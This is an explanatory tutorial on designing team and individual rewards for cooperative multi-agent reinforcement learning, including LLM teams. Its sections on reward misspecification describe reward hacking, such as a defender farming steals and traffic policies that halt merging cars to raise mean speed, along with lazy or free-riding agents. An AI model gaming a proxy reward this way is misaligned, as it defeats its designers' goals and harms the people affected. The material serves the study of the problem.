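# Setting objectives for a team of learning agents and for each member, and how hand-written skill rewards go wrong

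## Team rewards, individual rewards and skills

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error, without being shown the right actions. The agent acts and receives a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment. In the cooperative branch, they share a goal. Examples are robots fetching goods in a warehouse, traffic signals on a road network, and the players on one side of a video game. A designer has to express the shared goal as numbers, which means deciding what earns the team a reward, whether each agent also gets a reward of its own, and where the individual rewards come from.

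In this example, three simulated footballers must learn to score against three opponents that follow a fixed script. The set-up follows an experiment by Yang, Borovikov and Zha (2020), in *Hierarchical Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Skill Discovery*, who trained agents in a simplified simulator of team sports. At each time step, a player can do nothing, shoot, pass to one of the team's three numbered players or move in one of four directions. These nine actions include a pass to itself, which has no effect. A match ends with the first goal, or as a draw after 500 steps.

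### Policy, reward and return

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions, and learning means changing that rule. The policy takes in what the agent has observed and outputs an action or a probability for each action.

A team reward is a single number, given to every agent, for what the team as a whole achieved. An individual reward goes to one agent and may differ from what its teammates get. Yang and colleagues gave all three of their players the same team reward: +1 for scoring and −1 for conceding, +0.1 when the team won the ball and −0.1 when it lost it, and +0.001 for each step with the ball and −0.001 for each step without it.

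The return is the sum of the rewards over a match, with a reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A γ near 0 favours immediate rewards, and a γ near 1 gives future ones more weight (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022, *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*). Yang and colleagues used 0.99, which makes a goal at step 50 worth 0.61 and a goal at step 300 only 0.05. A team that wins the ball at step 10 and scores at step 60 has a return of about 0.1 × 0.90 + 1 × 0.55 = 0.64, ignoring the small possession reward. Because chance affects every match, the algorithm tries to raise the expected return, the average over many matches, which textbooks write as J(π) for a policy π.

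### A team in which each player sees only part of the pitch

Real teammates rarely see everything. The standard model for such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which came out of planning research in the early 2000s. The definition by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, has these parts, here filled in with the footballers:

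- a set of states: where all six players are, how fast they move, who has the ball;
- a set of actions for each player, with 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 possible joint actions per step;
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and the joint action;
- a set of observations for each player, and the probability of each combination of observations once the new state is reached;
- one reward function, which turns the state and the joint action into a single number for the whole team.

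The problem definition also includes a time limit or a discount factor. Each player has a local policy, which maps the history of what that player has observed to an action. The history matters because a player does better if it remembers seeing the ball roll behind a defender two steps ago. The three local policies together form the joint policy, and a solution is a joint policy with the highest expected return.

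Finding the best team policy exactly is infeasible in all but tiny cases. Bernstein and colleagues proved that with two or more agents the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it exists, and the worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time. Counting policies as Amato (2024) does in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* shows how large the search is. If each footballer can distinguish only "ball near" from "ball far" and the match lasts three steps, there are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible histories. With nine actions available, each player then has 9^7, or about 4.8 million, policies, and a team of three has roughly 10^20. Learning algorithms instead sample matches and improve the policies gradually.

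Yang and colleagues study an easier case. Their simulator gives each player the relative positions and velocities of all the others, and they call the game fully observable. Wong and colleagues use the term "team Markov game" only for a team that shares a reward and sees the full state. We can therefore learn little from this simulator about players that lose sight of one another.

The Dec-POMDP also covers newer kinds of team, such as groups of language models (programs that generate text). In the September 2026 version of his introduction, Amato describes work that trains several of these models to cooperate. Each model's observation is its prompt, and its action is a complete response. The horizon is the limit on dialogue turns, and all the models share one reward.

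A Dec-POMDP, by definition, has a single reward that all the agents share. Once a designer gives agents individual rewards that differ, the problem becomes a more general game, in which one player can gain while the team loses. Designers take this risk because a shared reward is hard to learn from. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that when one agent acts well and another unhelpfully, the agents can't tell from the shared reward whose action earned it. This is the problem of credit assignment.

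### Training together, playing apart

Most current methods use centralised training for decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm can use any available information, such as the true state, the observations and actions of all three footballers, and an estimate of how good their joint action was. During the match, each player has only its own policy and history. Amato notes that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined the approach. He considers training centralised if it uses any information that the agents lack when they act.

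It is the most popular approach without always being the best. Amato reports that a centralised critic, a value estimate that uses every agent's information during training, is under mild assumptions theoretically no better than separate critics, and that in practice the two often perform alike. (The alternative of one controller that picks all three players' actions during the match needs fast, reliable communication, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team.)

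The reward is used only during training. A trained footballer's policy does not take the reward as an input, so the player can play a match without anyone computing it. Any bad habits the player learned from mistakes in the reward remain after training.

### Picking a skill before picking an action

A footballer with an ordinary policy makes up to 500 choices in a match, and a goal may depend on a pass made long before it. A two-level agent has a high-level policy that picks a skill, a way of behaving such as defending, and keeps it for a fixed number of steps. Its low-level policy uses the chosen skill and the current observation to pick each move. With skills that last 10 steps, as in the main experiments of Yang and colleagues, each player makes 50 high-level choices in a full match. The players can then learn to coordinate over who attacks and who stays back, which is a much smaller problem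 than coordinating individual moves.

The high level can learn from the team reward. The low level needs something more, since the team reward alone gives it no reason to behave differently under the label "defend" than under the label "attack". The obvious remedy is a skill reward, a reward written to train one skill. For one of their comparisons Yang and colleagues wrote two: +1 to an attacker that scores while in possession, and +1 to a defender that steals the ball from an opponent. (Their own method does without these and uses an intrinsic reward, one that the learning system computes for itself.)

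### When a stand-in reward is misspecified

Nobody wants steals for their own sake. The steal reward is a stand-in for something the designer does want, namely that the team wins, and a stand-in is misspecified if behaviour that the designer did not want can raise it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this exact. Let J₁ be the expected return under the stand-in and J₂ the expected return under the true reward. The pair is hackable, for a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

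J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, some change of policy raises the stand-in's return and lowers the true one. Here is a case with invented numbers, without discounting, for a longer match that does not stop at the first goal:

| The defender's policy | Steals per match (return under the skill reward) | Goals scored minus goals conceded (return under the true reward) |
|---|---|---|
| A: steal the ball and pass it forward | 2 | +0.5 |
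| B: steal the ball, let the opponent take it back, steal it again | 8 | −0.3 |

Going from A to B adds six steals but leaves the team 0.8 of a goal worse off. An algorithm given only the middle column will select B.

Some simplified rewards avoid this flaw. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. A proxy reward that counts the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (true value 1) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (true value 2). Roughly, a designer can leave things out of the reward as long as together they are not worth more than any one thing that stays in.

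Such safe cases depend on a short list of possible policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that once the set includes every policy that randomizes among actions, a stand-in that ranks any policy above another is unhackable only if it ranks all of them exactly as the true reward does. Their proof covers one agent that fully observes a finite environment. It applies to a footballer who fully observes such an environment and whose teammates keep their policies fixed, but the paper does not cover a whole team learning at once.

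If nearly every stand-in is hackable, the label alone is a poor guide to danger, and Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". A hackable reward may still train good players, because training may never reach the harmful change of policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also finds the standard for an unhackable reward too restrictive and offers a different test. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates that test formally and describes it as less strict. The test needs a reference policy, such as how the footballers played before anyone rewarded steals. The stand-in must correlate with the true reward under that policy. It is hackable if the policy that is best by the stand-in earns a lower true return than the reference policy.

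Suppose A is the reference policy, steals and goals go together in A's play, and B is the best policy for steals. Then the steal reward fails this test as well, since B's −0.3 is less than A's +0.5. Now change the numbers so that B earns +0.6, and add a policy C with 3 steals and +0.9. Moving from C to B still gains steals and loses goals, so the reward is still hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition. But it passes the newer test, because training on steals improves the team's result from +0.5 to +0.6. The newer test is closer to what designers worry about in practice, though it needs a sensible reference policy.

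### The problem as Yang, Borovikov and Zha put it

Yang and colleagues claim that splitting a team objective such as "scoring a goal" into many sub-objectives is "extremely difficult without expert knowledge", which may be hard to get for competitive team sports. They offer no source for this claim. They also say that writing a reward by hand for each skill is "prone to misspecification" when there are many agents and the state has many dimensions, and that it can cause unintended behaviour.

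Yang and colleagues support their claim about misspecification by citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and colleagues. It describes two ways a designer can write down the wrong objective. The objective may ignore parts of the environment that it would be harmful to disturb, or it may allow a clever, easy solution that technically meets the objective but defeats its purpose. Its running example is a single cleaning robot. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to skill rewards for a team, which is plausible, but they do not test it.

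Their one relevant result even suggests the opposite. Agents trained on the two hand-written skill rewards beat the scripted opponents more often than agents trained by any other method in the paper, including the one it proposes. Yang and colleagues had included this variant as a rough guide to the highest win rate to expect. It was an easy test of hand-written rewards, though, with two one-line rewards, three players a side and a state of only 34 numbers. Such rewards could work much less well for a dozen skills, but the paper contains no evidence of that.

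### The designer's choices, in order

1. What does the team reward score? Goals alone match the aim but come rarely. A bonus for winning the ball gives the players something to learn from sooner, and is already a stand-in.
2. Do all the players learn from that number as it stands, or does each get an individual reward computed from it?
3. Should the team's goal be divided into subtasks, such as defending and attacking, and if so, what rule settles who does which and when?
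4. Who writes the rewards that train the skills? If a person does, someone also has to look for policies like B before the match and repair the reward that allows them.
5. Could the learning system take over that work, either by learning each agent's reward or by discovering skills for which nobody wrote one?

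## Writing the reward for the whole team

The designer of a team reward must decide whether to reward only the final outcome or also progress towards it, how to combine the members' results, whether to penalize effort, and what to subtract when opponents gain. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, trained teams of language models with a short team reward and explained most of its parts, which makes their study a convenient guide to these choices.

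Each of their teams consists of copies of one small language model, four of them during training. There is no leader and there are no roles. Every agent works on its own copy of the task and learns about its teammates only through messages, which agents are free to send or not and to read or not. The teams had two tasks:

- Pooling numbers. Each agent holds one private number between 1 and 99, and the team must produce the sorted list of all the numbers. No agent can do this alone.
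- Exploring a maze. The agents search a branching maze of 391 rooms with 27 possible places for the exit. Any agent can find the exit by itself, but four agents who tell each other where they have looked can avoid searching the same branch twice.

The team reward is

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × f).

S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Models generate text in short pieces called tokens, and f is the share of its token allowance that the team used. In the maze, each agent may generate 8,192 tokens, so a team of four has 32,768. If the team succeeds after using half of them, it earns 1 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.875. A success that uses the whole allowance earns 0.75, and a failure earns 0 regardless of how many tokens the team used.

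### Outcome or progress

Jha and colleagues reward a team only for its final answer. Eight separate teams attempt the same problem, and the algorithm compares their rewards. It then makes everything that above-average teams did more likely, including each member's private reasoning and messages, and everything that below-average teams did less likely. When all eight teams fail, they all earn 0, so the agents learn nothing from that problem.

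The usual worry about outcome rewards is that teams that rarely succeed will have little to learn from. Before training, the number-pooling teams solved 1.6% of the test problems. At that rate, at least one of eight attempts succeeds on only about 12% of problems (1 − 0.984⁸), so the teams would have learned nothing from most problems at first. Yet after 200 updates they solved 93%. Maze teams that began from the untrained base model started at a similar 2.6% but reached only 13.5% after the same number of updates. Rare success at the start is therefore a poor predictor of whether an outcome reward will work. To get around the problem in the maze, Jha and colleagues first trained the model to imitate scripted explorers in smaller mazes, which raised success to 85% before any reinforcement learning.

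The other way around this problem is to reward progress, as Yang and colleagues did with their +0.1 for winning the ball. *Stronger-MAS* (2025), which also trains teams of language models, uses shortest-path signals in a planning task and rules of thumb for spotting hopeless positions in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Someone has to work these out for every new task. For comparison, the study also tests a team reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, plus a small check that each agent's output has a valid format. This version carries over between tasks unchanged.

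A progress reward also needs protection against agents that collect it without getting closer to the goal. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) rewards an agent for messages that help its teammates find the right option. It measures this help by surprisal, the −log₂ of the probability that a teammate gives to the correct option. A message that raises this probability from 1/4 to 1/2 lowers surprisal from 2 bits to 1. But an agent could invent a fact that happens to push its teammates towards the right option, so a drop in surprisal does not by itself earn a positive reward. The measure can also undervalue a true fact, which may raise surprisal until other facts put it in context.

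The company behind the Kimi models dealt with the same risk by making its progress rewards temporary. One model, the orchestrator, splits a task among sub-agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes the orchestrator's reward as the task outcome, plus λ₁ times a bonus for real speed-up from parallel work, plus λ₂ times a bonus for sub-agents that finish. Both weights shrink to zero during training. The bonuses encourage the orchestrator to try parallel work early on, but by the end it can no longer gain by launching sub-agents it doesn't need. The idea is sensible, but the company has not published enough detail for anyone else to reproduce the result.

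### Best, sum or average

When each member produces a result of its own, the designer needs a rule for combining them. Counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the three obvious rules give these team scores:

| Team | Best | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 agents, 1 correct | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 agents, all correct | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 agents, 4 correct | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |

Jha and colleagues score the team by its best result. They reject the sum because it rewards a team just for being larger. In the table, eight agents score as much when half of them are wrong as four agents who are all right. They reject the average because every agent would then gain from its own correct answer, so the agents would tend to work alone first and then debate until they agreed. With the best result, extra agents raise the score only if they help the team succeed where it would otherwise have failed.

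That reasoning fits a task that needs only one success, such as finding an exit. It would suit warehouse robots badly, because each delivered parcel has its own value and the sum is the natural score. Scoring a team by its best result also hides errors. In the number task, where a grader already has the answer, three wrong lists and one right one count as a full success. A user who received those four lists without a grader would not know which to trust.

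A designer who needs the team to agree can reward agreement directly. *COSAC* (2026) trains teams on multiple-choice questions and blends two scores. The average is the share of agents that chose the correct letter. The consensus score is the share that chose the team's most common letter, or 0 if that letter is wrong. The two scores can differ only when the most common letter is wrong. If one agent is right and three choose the same wrong letter, the average is 0.25 and the consensus score is 0. (The best-result rule would give this team 1.) The weighting of the two scores therefore determines how much reward a team gets for a correct minority.

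*Avalon-M1* (2026) takes the option that Jha and colleagues reject. One agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists, and all of them learn from a single collective score, with no individual credit. According to Jha and colleagues, that score sums the rewards over all the agents, and an organisation is penalised for hiring fewer agents than its budget allows. Encouraging size may make sense for a designer who wants to study large organisations, but it means that the number of agents partly reflects the reward and is weak evidence that the task needed so many.

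### Charging for effort, and for what opponents gain

The token charge in the *s³* reward is meant to discourage waste, such as redundant messages. Jha and colleagues charge only teams that succeed, and the charge is at most 0.25, so even the most wasteful success (0.75) earns more than any failure. If they had charged every team, with R = S − 0.25 × f, a failing team that used its whole allowance would get −0.25 and one that gave up at once would get 0. When nearly all teams fail, as they did at the start of number pooling, the easiest way to raise the reward would be to give up sooner, and the teams might never learn how to succeed.

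A small penalty on token use can still have a large effect late in training. The algorithm subtracts the eight teams' average reward from each team's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. Once all eight teams succeed, their rewards differ only because of token use, and dividing by the now-small standard deviation scales those differences up to the usual size. This may help explain why the number-pooling teams' messages fell from a peak average of 74 characters to 41 by the end of training.

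A designer can also penalize the team for delay. *Avalon-M1* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a recent Chinese language model, learned from a team outcome reward with such a penalty and a bonus for collaboration. The bonus rewards a way of working, whereas Jha and colleagues do not reward messages and let agents discover whether sending them is useful.

In a game with opponents, the designer must also decide how much to penalize the other side's gains. The footballers of Yang and colleagues gain 1 point for scoring and lose 1 for conceding. Without that penalty, a defeat and a draw would both be worth 0, apart from the small possession rewards, and the players would have little reason to defend a draw in the last minutes. Too large a penalty makes them too cautious. In an invented example, an attacking style wins 50% of its matches and loses 40%, while a defensive style always draws. If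 a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −w, attack averages 0.5 − 0.4w and defence averages 0, so defence becomes the better style when w exceeds 1.25. The reward for agents in the video game Roller Champions included an opponent penalty of adjustable size.

### Team reward against individual reward

Jha and colleagues also tested whether the team reward was needed. In one comparison, the agents could still exchange messages, but each was rewarded only for its own success, with the same token penalty. In another, the model learned by imitating successful teams, with no reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of test problems that teams of four solved after training.

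| Training | Pooling numbers | Exploring the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 93.2% | 89.6% |
| Individual reward | 12.5% | 90.6% |
| Imitation of successful teams | 34.9% | not tested |
| Team reward, no messages | not tested | 70.3% |

In number pooling, the team reward did much better than the individual reward. In the maze, the two differed by about 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 1.6, which was not statistically significant.

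Jha and colleagues explain the number-pooling result as a public-goods problem, where everyone gains if all contribute but each does better by letting others contribute. An agent needs its teammates' numbers to submit a correct list, but sending its own number uses tokens and does nothing for its own list. Under individual rewards, sending therefore earns nothing, and if every agent waits for the others to send, none can answer. Under the team reward, an agent gains whenever any teammate answers correctly, so sending is worthwhile.

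The agents' behavior during training fits this account. Late in training with individual rewards, an agent that never sent a message was correct 5.6% of the time, against 1.8% for agents that did, while its team succeeded about 6 percentage points less often. Both rates are tiny and the comparison is a correlation, but it shows that the reward favored sending nothing. In three quarters of the failed teams, at least one agent had sent nothing. Under the team reward, about 80% of teams settled on the most efficient routine possible, in which every agent sends its number to everyone exactly once.

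Many of the silent agents seem to have lost track of what they were doing, and there is little sign that they were free-riding on purpose. All the agents had the same prompt, which described a single shared reward, but the silent ones mentioned reward or credit in only 1% of their turns. In 47% of their turns, they were planning to send their number. Of the agents whose first turn was cut off by a teammate's message, 54% never sent anything, compared with 16% of the rest. Training with the team reward corrected this. Early on, a typical agent wrote 700 to 880 words of private reasoning before its first action. By the end of training, it wrote 65 words, and every agent sent its number before a message could interrupt it. Individual rewards provided no training signal to correct the same lapse.

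*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reports a related conflict in larger models, in which an agent gives up some of its own reward to look up information that benefits the team. The experiments vary how much the team's success counts in the agent's reward. As that weight grew, one model's team success rose from 11% to 78%. For Nemotron-3 Ultra, going from no weight to full weight raised team success by 29 points and reduced how often agents kept their own local reward by 42 points. A shared reward can give agents a reason to help, but they may still do it badly. Another model looked up more information as the weight grew, but even at full weight it passed the information on in only 14% of cases, and its teams never succeeded.

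In the maze, Jha and colleagues see no such conflict, since any agent can reach the exit alone and reports from teammates help it do so. Agents therefore benefit from receiving reports, but it is less clear that they gain by sending them. Under individual rewards, only the agent that reached the exit earned anything, and reporting a dead end helps a rival get there first. The experiment is a weak test of this because both groups started from the same demonstrations, in which the scripted explorers report every branch they have finished. Those demonstrations brought both groups to 84.9%. Reinforcement learning then added only 4.7 points with the team reward and 5.7 with individual rewards, which left little room for a difference to appear.

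Jha and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. They used two tasks and small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and trained each condition only once. Their error bars come from testing the same trained model six times on 32 problems, so they leave out the variation between training runs. A second run could easily reverse a 1-point gap, but an 81-point gap would probably remain. The results also depended on team size. After training with four agents, the team-reward model still led the other two in number pooling by more than 50 points with eight agents and by 18 points with twelve, but all the methods did badly with sixteen.

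### When the team reward itself is wrong

A shared reward stops agents from gaining at the team's expense, but it can still lead the whole team to pursue the wrong goal. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) shows this with simulated cars joining a highway from an on-ramp. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving. A learned policy sets the acceleration of the remaining, autonomous cars, using their own positions and speeds and those of the cars directly ahead and behind. The true reward favours short average commutes and smooth driving. For training, Pan and colleagues replaced commute time with the cars' mean speed, which seems like almost the same measure.

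Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks learned to stop the autonomous cars on the ramp, leaving the people in them stuck there. Mean speed went up because the cars on the highway, which greatly outnumber those on the ramp, no longer had to brake for merging cars.

The two measures differ in this invented example. Twenty cars are on a one-kilometre stretch of highway and one car is waiting to join.

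| Policy | Speed on the highway | Speed of the joining car | Mean speed | Mean travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 18 m/s | 10 m/s | 17.6 m/s | 58 s |
| Hold the car back for ten minutes or more | 20 m/s | 0 m/s | 19.0 m/s | at least 76 s |

An average of speeds limits how much one car's delay can count, because a stopped car contributes only a single zero to the twenty-one speeds. An average of travel times has no such limit, because the car's time keeps growing for as long as it waits.

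A single policy controls all the autonomous cars, so the experiment doesn't test how a team of separate learners divides credit or learns to coordinate. It is still relevant to team rewards because the policy maximises a score for the whole road. Several learners sharing that score would have the same incentive to stop on the ramp, although whether they would learn to do so as readily is an open question.

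"Larger" is also relative, since the network that Pan and colleagues used as their example of acceptable driving in this task had a single layer of four units. They trained policies of different sizes on mean speed, and of the 23 they could label clearly, one of the researchers judged 7 to be problematic. Across four simulated settings (traffic, epidemic control, blood glucose and an Atari game), they tried nine flawed rewards. Five of these lowered the true reward, and in four of the five the drop came suddenly as the networks grew, so testing only small networks would have given a designer little warning.

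*Correlated Proxies*, a later paper, finds that higher mean speeds go with shorter commutes when the autonomous cars drive as people do, so mean speed looks like a sound stand-in on ordinary traffic. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation between mean speed and the true objective in the same task, but they measured it on the policies they were training. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so data on human driving would not have exposed the flaw.

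*Correlated Proxies* also reports five training runs for each method. The median true reward, in thousands, was −57.4 for policies trained on mean speed and −2.3 for the human-like driving they started from. Penalising policies for reaching situations that are rare in human-like driving raised the median to −1.15, close to the −0.93 of policies trained on the true reward. However, the −1.15 came from the best of several penalty strengths, and choosing the best one required knowing the true reward.

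Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object to that step. Their method assumes only that the true reward has some correlation r with the stand-in under ordinary driving, and it trains the policy against the worst reward that fits this assumption. They choose r without looking at the true reward, and for traffic they chose 0.3, a weak correlation. Their policies beat the earlier method on worst-case reward, but the policies were trained for that. On the true reward, they claim only to be competitive.

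A designer can also repair the reward itself. Two later studies of highway merging, in which several cars learn, add terms that discourage cars from stopping. *Z-Merge* (2025) penalises queues and has a "deadlock penalty" that grows as a car nears the end of the merging lane. *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026) penalises the time that cars spend below a minimum speed and counts the cars that reach their destination. But each added term needs a weight, and the weight can be wrong too. When Pan and colleagues kept all the right terms in a traffic reward but set the penalty for changing lanes too low, the true reward fell. It did not fall when they set the penalty for acceleration too low.

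## Turning the team reward into a signal for each agent

Most of the variation in a team reward has little to do with any one member. Suppose the reward is the sum of N independent contributions, one per agent, with equal variance. Each agent then accounts for 1/N of the reward's variance, which is a third in a team of three and 1% in a team of a hundred.

The learning algorithm has to average away the other agents' contributions to the team reward. If each of the N agents' contributions has variance σ² and two of an agent's actions differ in value by δ, telling those actions apart takes a number of trials proportional to Nσ²/δ², so doubling the team roughly doubles the trials needed. In *TAR2*, Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025) derive the same roughly linear growth for the noise in policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy by small steps in the direction that seems to raise the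 return.

### How many trials a shared reward costs

Bagnell and Ng (2005) proved in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* that even a cleverer algorithm cannot do much better in the worst case. In their simple problem, each of n agents has two actions, one earning 1 and the other 0, and nobody knows which is which. A trial lasts one step, and the algorithm sees only the average of the n rewards.

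The proof counts possibilities. An average of n zeros and ones can take n + 1 values, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)^m different records of rewards. A learner without randomness ends up with one policy for each record. Any given policy is close to perfect on only a tiny fraction of the possible problems, at most e^(−0.32n) of them. A learner with too few possible records therefore fails on most problems. To succeed reliably it needs

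m ≥ (0.32n − 1.39) / ln(n + 1).

Bagnell and Ng apply this to a city with 100,000 traffic lights, where each trial takes a day, and estimate that it would take on the order of 100,000 days. That estimate leaves out the formula's constant and logarithm. With them included, the formula gives about 2,800 days, or seven and a half years, which is still far too long.

If each agent sees its own reward, one trial solves the whole problem. Everyone tries the first action, those that earn 1 keep it, and the others switch. Noisy rewards and changing states require more trials, but their number grows only with the logarithm of n, which doubles when the team goes from 100 agents to 10,000. The growth is this slow because each agent's chance of a bad estimate falls exponentially with the number of trials, while the chance that at least one of n agents has a bad estimate is at most n times as large.

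This result holds only if the team reward is the average of the local ones, each agent's next state depends on only a few neighbours, and the algorithm knows who those neighbours are. The algorithm also needs a way of exploring that reaches every local situation often enough, which Bagnell and Ng call "a fairly strong assumption". They add that random actions would work but would need more trials. Even then, finding a good policy from the estimated model can take a lot of computation. Traffic lights roughly fit these conditions because each junction has its own throughput, but footballers don't because a goal is not the sum of three individual rewards.

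Bagnell and Ng also tried a ring of computers that fail at random, and more often when a neighbour is down. Each agent decides whether to reboot its machine. Agents that learned from local rewards, which cover only their neighbourhood, needed about the same number of examples at every size up to more than 100 machines. With the global reward, the number of examples needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. But the agents using local rewards weren't guaranteed to find the best policy for the whole ring, because a local reward leaves out harm done further away.

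### Lazy agents

A shared reward can also stop one member from learning. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, who introduced value-decomposition networks in 2017, called such a member a "lazy agent". After one agent learns something useful, its teammate's exploration gets in the way and lowers the team reward, so the teammate learns to do very little. Their example is two footballers rewarded only for goals. The weaker shooter's attempts are worse on average, so it learns to avoid shooting and stays weaker for lack of practice.

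*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reports lazy agents in pairs of language models. One model plans and monitors, the other works through the steps, and training rewards correct answers. One model came to dominate while the other contributed little. The paper traces this behaviour to the training objective, which favours short exchanges because of how it divides by the number of turns, so the shared reward may not be the only cause. The proposed remedy includes a measure of how much each contribution influences what follows.

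Individual rewards don't always solve the problem either. In Jha and colleagues' number-pooling task, the agents that stayed silent had individual rewards. An individual reward helps when it lets the training algorithm detect the agent's useful work.

### Difference rewards

The difference reward compares what the team achieved with what it would have achieved without one of its members:

D_i = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ).

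Here G is the team's score, z is what all the agents did, and z₋ᵢ is the same record with agent i taken out. Suppose agent i switches from action a to action b while the others carry on as before. The second term does not involve agent i, so it stays the same, and

D_i(b) − D_i(a) = G(b) − G(a).

Whatever the agent gains by changing its own behaviour, the team gains too, and by exactly the same amount.

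This way of designing rewards comes from work at NASA around 2000. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, asked which individual rewards make a group of self-interested learners produce a good overall result. Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, set out the two tests that this theory applies to a candidate reward:

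- Factoredness. If an agent raises its own reward by changing its own behaviour, does the team's score rise as well?
- Learnability. How much does an agent's reward change when that agent acts differently, compared with how much it changes when the others do?

The team reward is factored by definition, since each agent's reward is the team's score. But its learnability is low, and falls as the team grows. Tumer and Agogino compare it to stock options, which give every employee a reason to help the company but motivate better in a small firm, where people can see their own effect on the share price.

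Suppose three robots can visit three sites. Site A is worth 10, B is worth 6 and C is worth 4, and each site counts once however many robots visit it. Robots 1 and 2 are at A and robot 3 is at B, so G = 10 + 6 = 16. The best arrangement, with one robot at each site, would score 20.

| Move | Reward equal to the value of the robot's site | Team score G | Difference reward of the robot that moves |
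|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 3 goes from B to A | 6 → 10 | 16 → 10 | 6 → 0 |
| Robot 1 goes from A to C | 10 → 4 | 16 → 20 | 0 → 4 |

If each robot earns the value of its site, robot 3 gains 4 by leaving B to join robots 1 and 2 at A, but the team loses 6. Robot 1 would lose 6 by moving from A to C, even though the team would gain 4. Difference rewards reverse both incentives. Robot 3 earns 16 − 10 = 6 at B, because without it the team would cover only site A. At A it would earn 10 − 10 = 0. Robot 1 earns 16 − 16 = 0 at A, since robot 2 is there anyway, and would earn 20 − 16 = 4 at C.

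The same example shows the gain in learnability. Suppose robot 3 stays at B while robot 1 goes to C. The team reward rises from 16 to 20, and an algorithm that trains robot 3 on the team reward will credit its choice of B for an improvement that robot 1 caused. Robot 3's difference reward is 6 before the move and 20 − 14 = 6 after it. The difference reward does change when a teammate's work overlaps with robot 3's own. If robot 1 went to B instead, robot 3's difference reward would fall to 0.

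Tumer and Agogino tested this on a larger scale. Forty simulated rovers had 20 steps to collect tokens of different values on a 20-by-20 grid. Only one rover could pick up each token. In one layout the valuable tokens lay in a corner. Rovers rewarded for their own tokens all headed there and collected less than rovers moving at random. Rovers given the team reward did slightly better but learned slowly, while those given difference rewards did very well. When the researchers increased the number of rovers towards 100, keeping the number of tokens and squares per rover constant, performance fell rapidly with the team reward but hardly at all with difference rewards.

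The selfish reward did worse on some maps than on others. When Tumer and Agogino added a ridge of fairly valuable tokens along one side, selfish rovers did much better, because they picked up useful tokens on the way even though they were all heading to the same place. When the valuable tokens lay in scattered clusters, the rovers did worse again. A designer who had tested only the map with the ridge might have concluded that individual rewards were good enough.

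A difference reward can also look odd at individual steps. Suppose a rover picks up a token worth 10 one step before a teammate would have taken it. The rover earns +10 for that step and −10 for the next, when the teammate finds the square empty. The total is correctly 0, because the team would have had the token anyway.

### What a difference reward needs, and where it fails

Computing D_i requires scoring a situation that never occurred. This is easy for the tokens, because the program can delete one rover's visits from the record and count again, repeating this for each rover. The program needs the formula for G and a record of where every rover went. The calculation also assumes that the other rovers would have done the same without this one.

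Each player's contribution is harder to work out in football, because without that player the ball would soon have gone somewhere else and everybody would have moved differently. A designer with a simulator could rerun the game from the moment of each decision, once for every player, and repeat each rerun several times because chance affects the result. Robots working in a real warehouse can't rerun events this way.

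Removing an agent may not make sense, so designers often replace its action with a default. Thakar, Dixit and Tumer, in *Multi-Objective Credit Assignment for Multiagent Systems*, give the example of a rover that never leaves its starting point. Any fixed default keeps the reward factored, by the same algebra as before, but the choice of default can change how clear the signal is. In the token task with 100 rovers, Tumer and Agogino got clearly better results by replacing each rover's action with an average over its possible actions than by removing the rover.

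A difference reward gives an agent no information about what its teammates are about to do. In the example with three sites, robot 1 or robot 2 can raise its own reward from 0 to 4 by moving to C while the other stays. If both move at once, A is empty, the team's score falls from 16 to 10, and both earn 0. An agent's gain equals the team's gain only if the others stay put.

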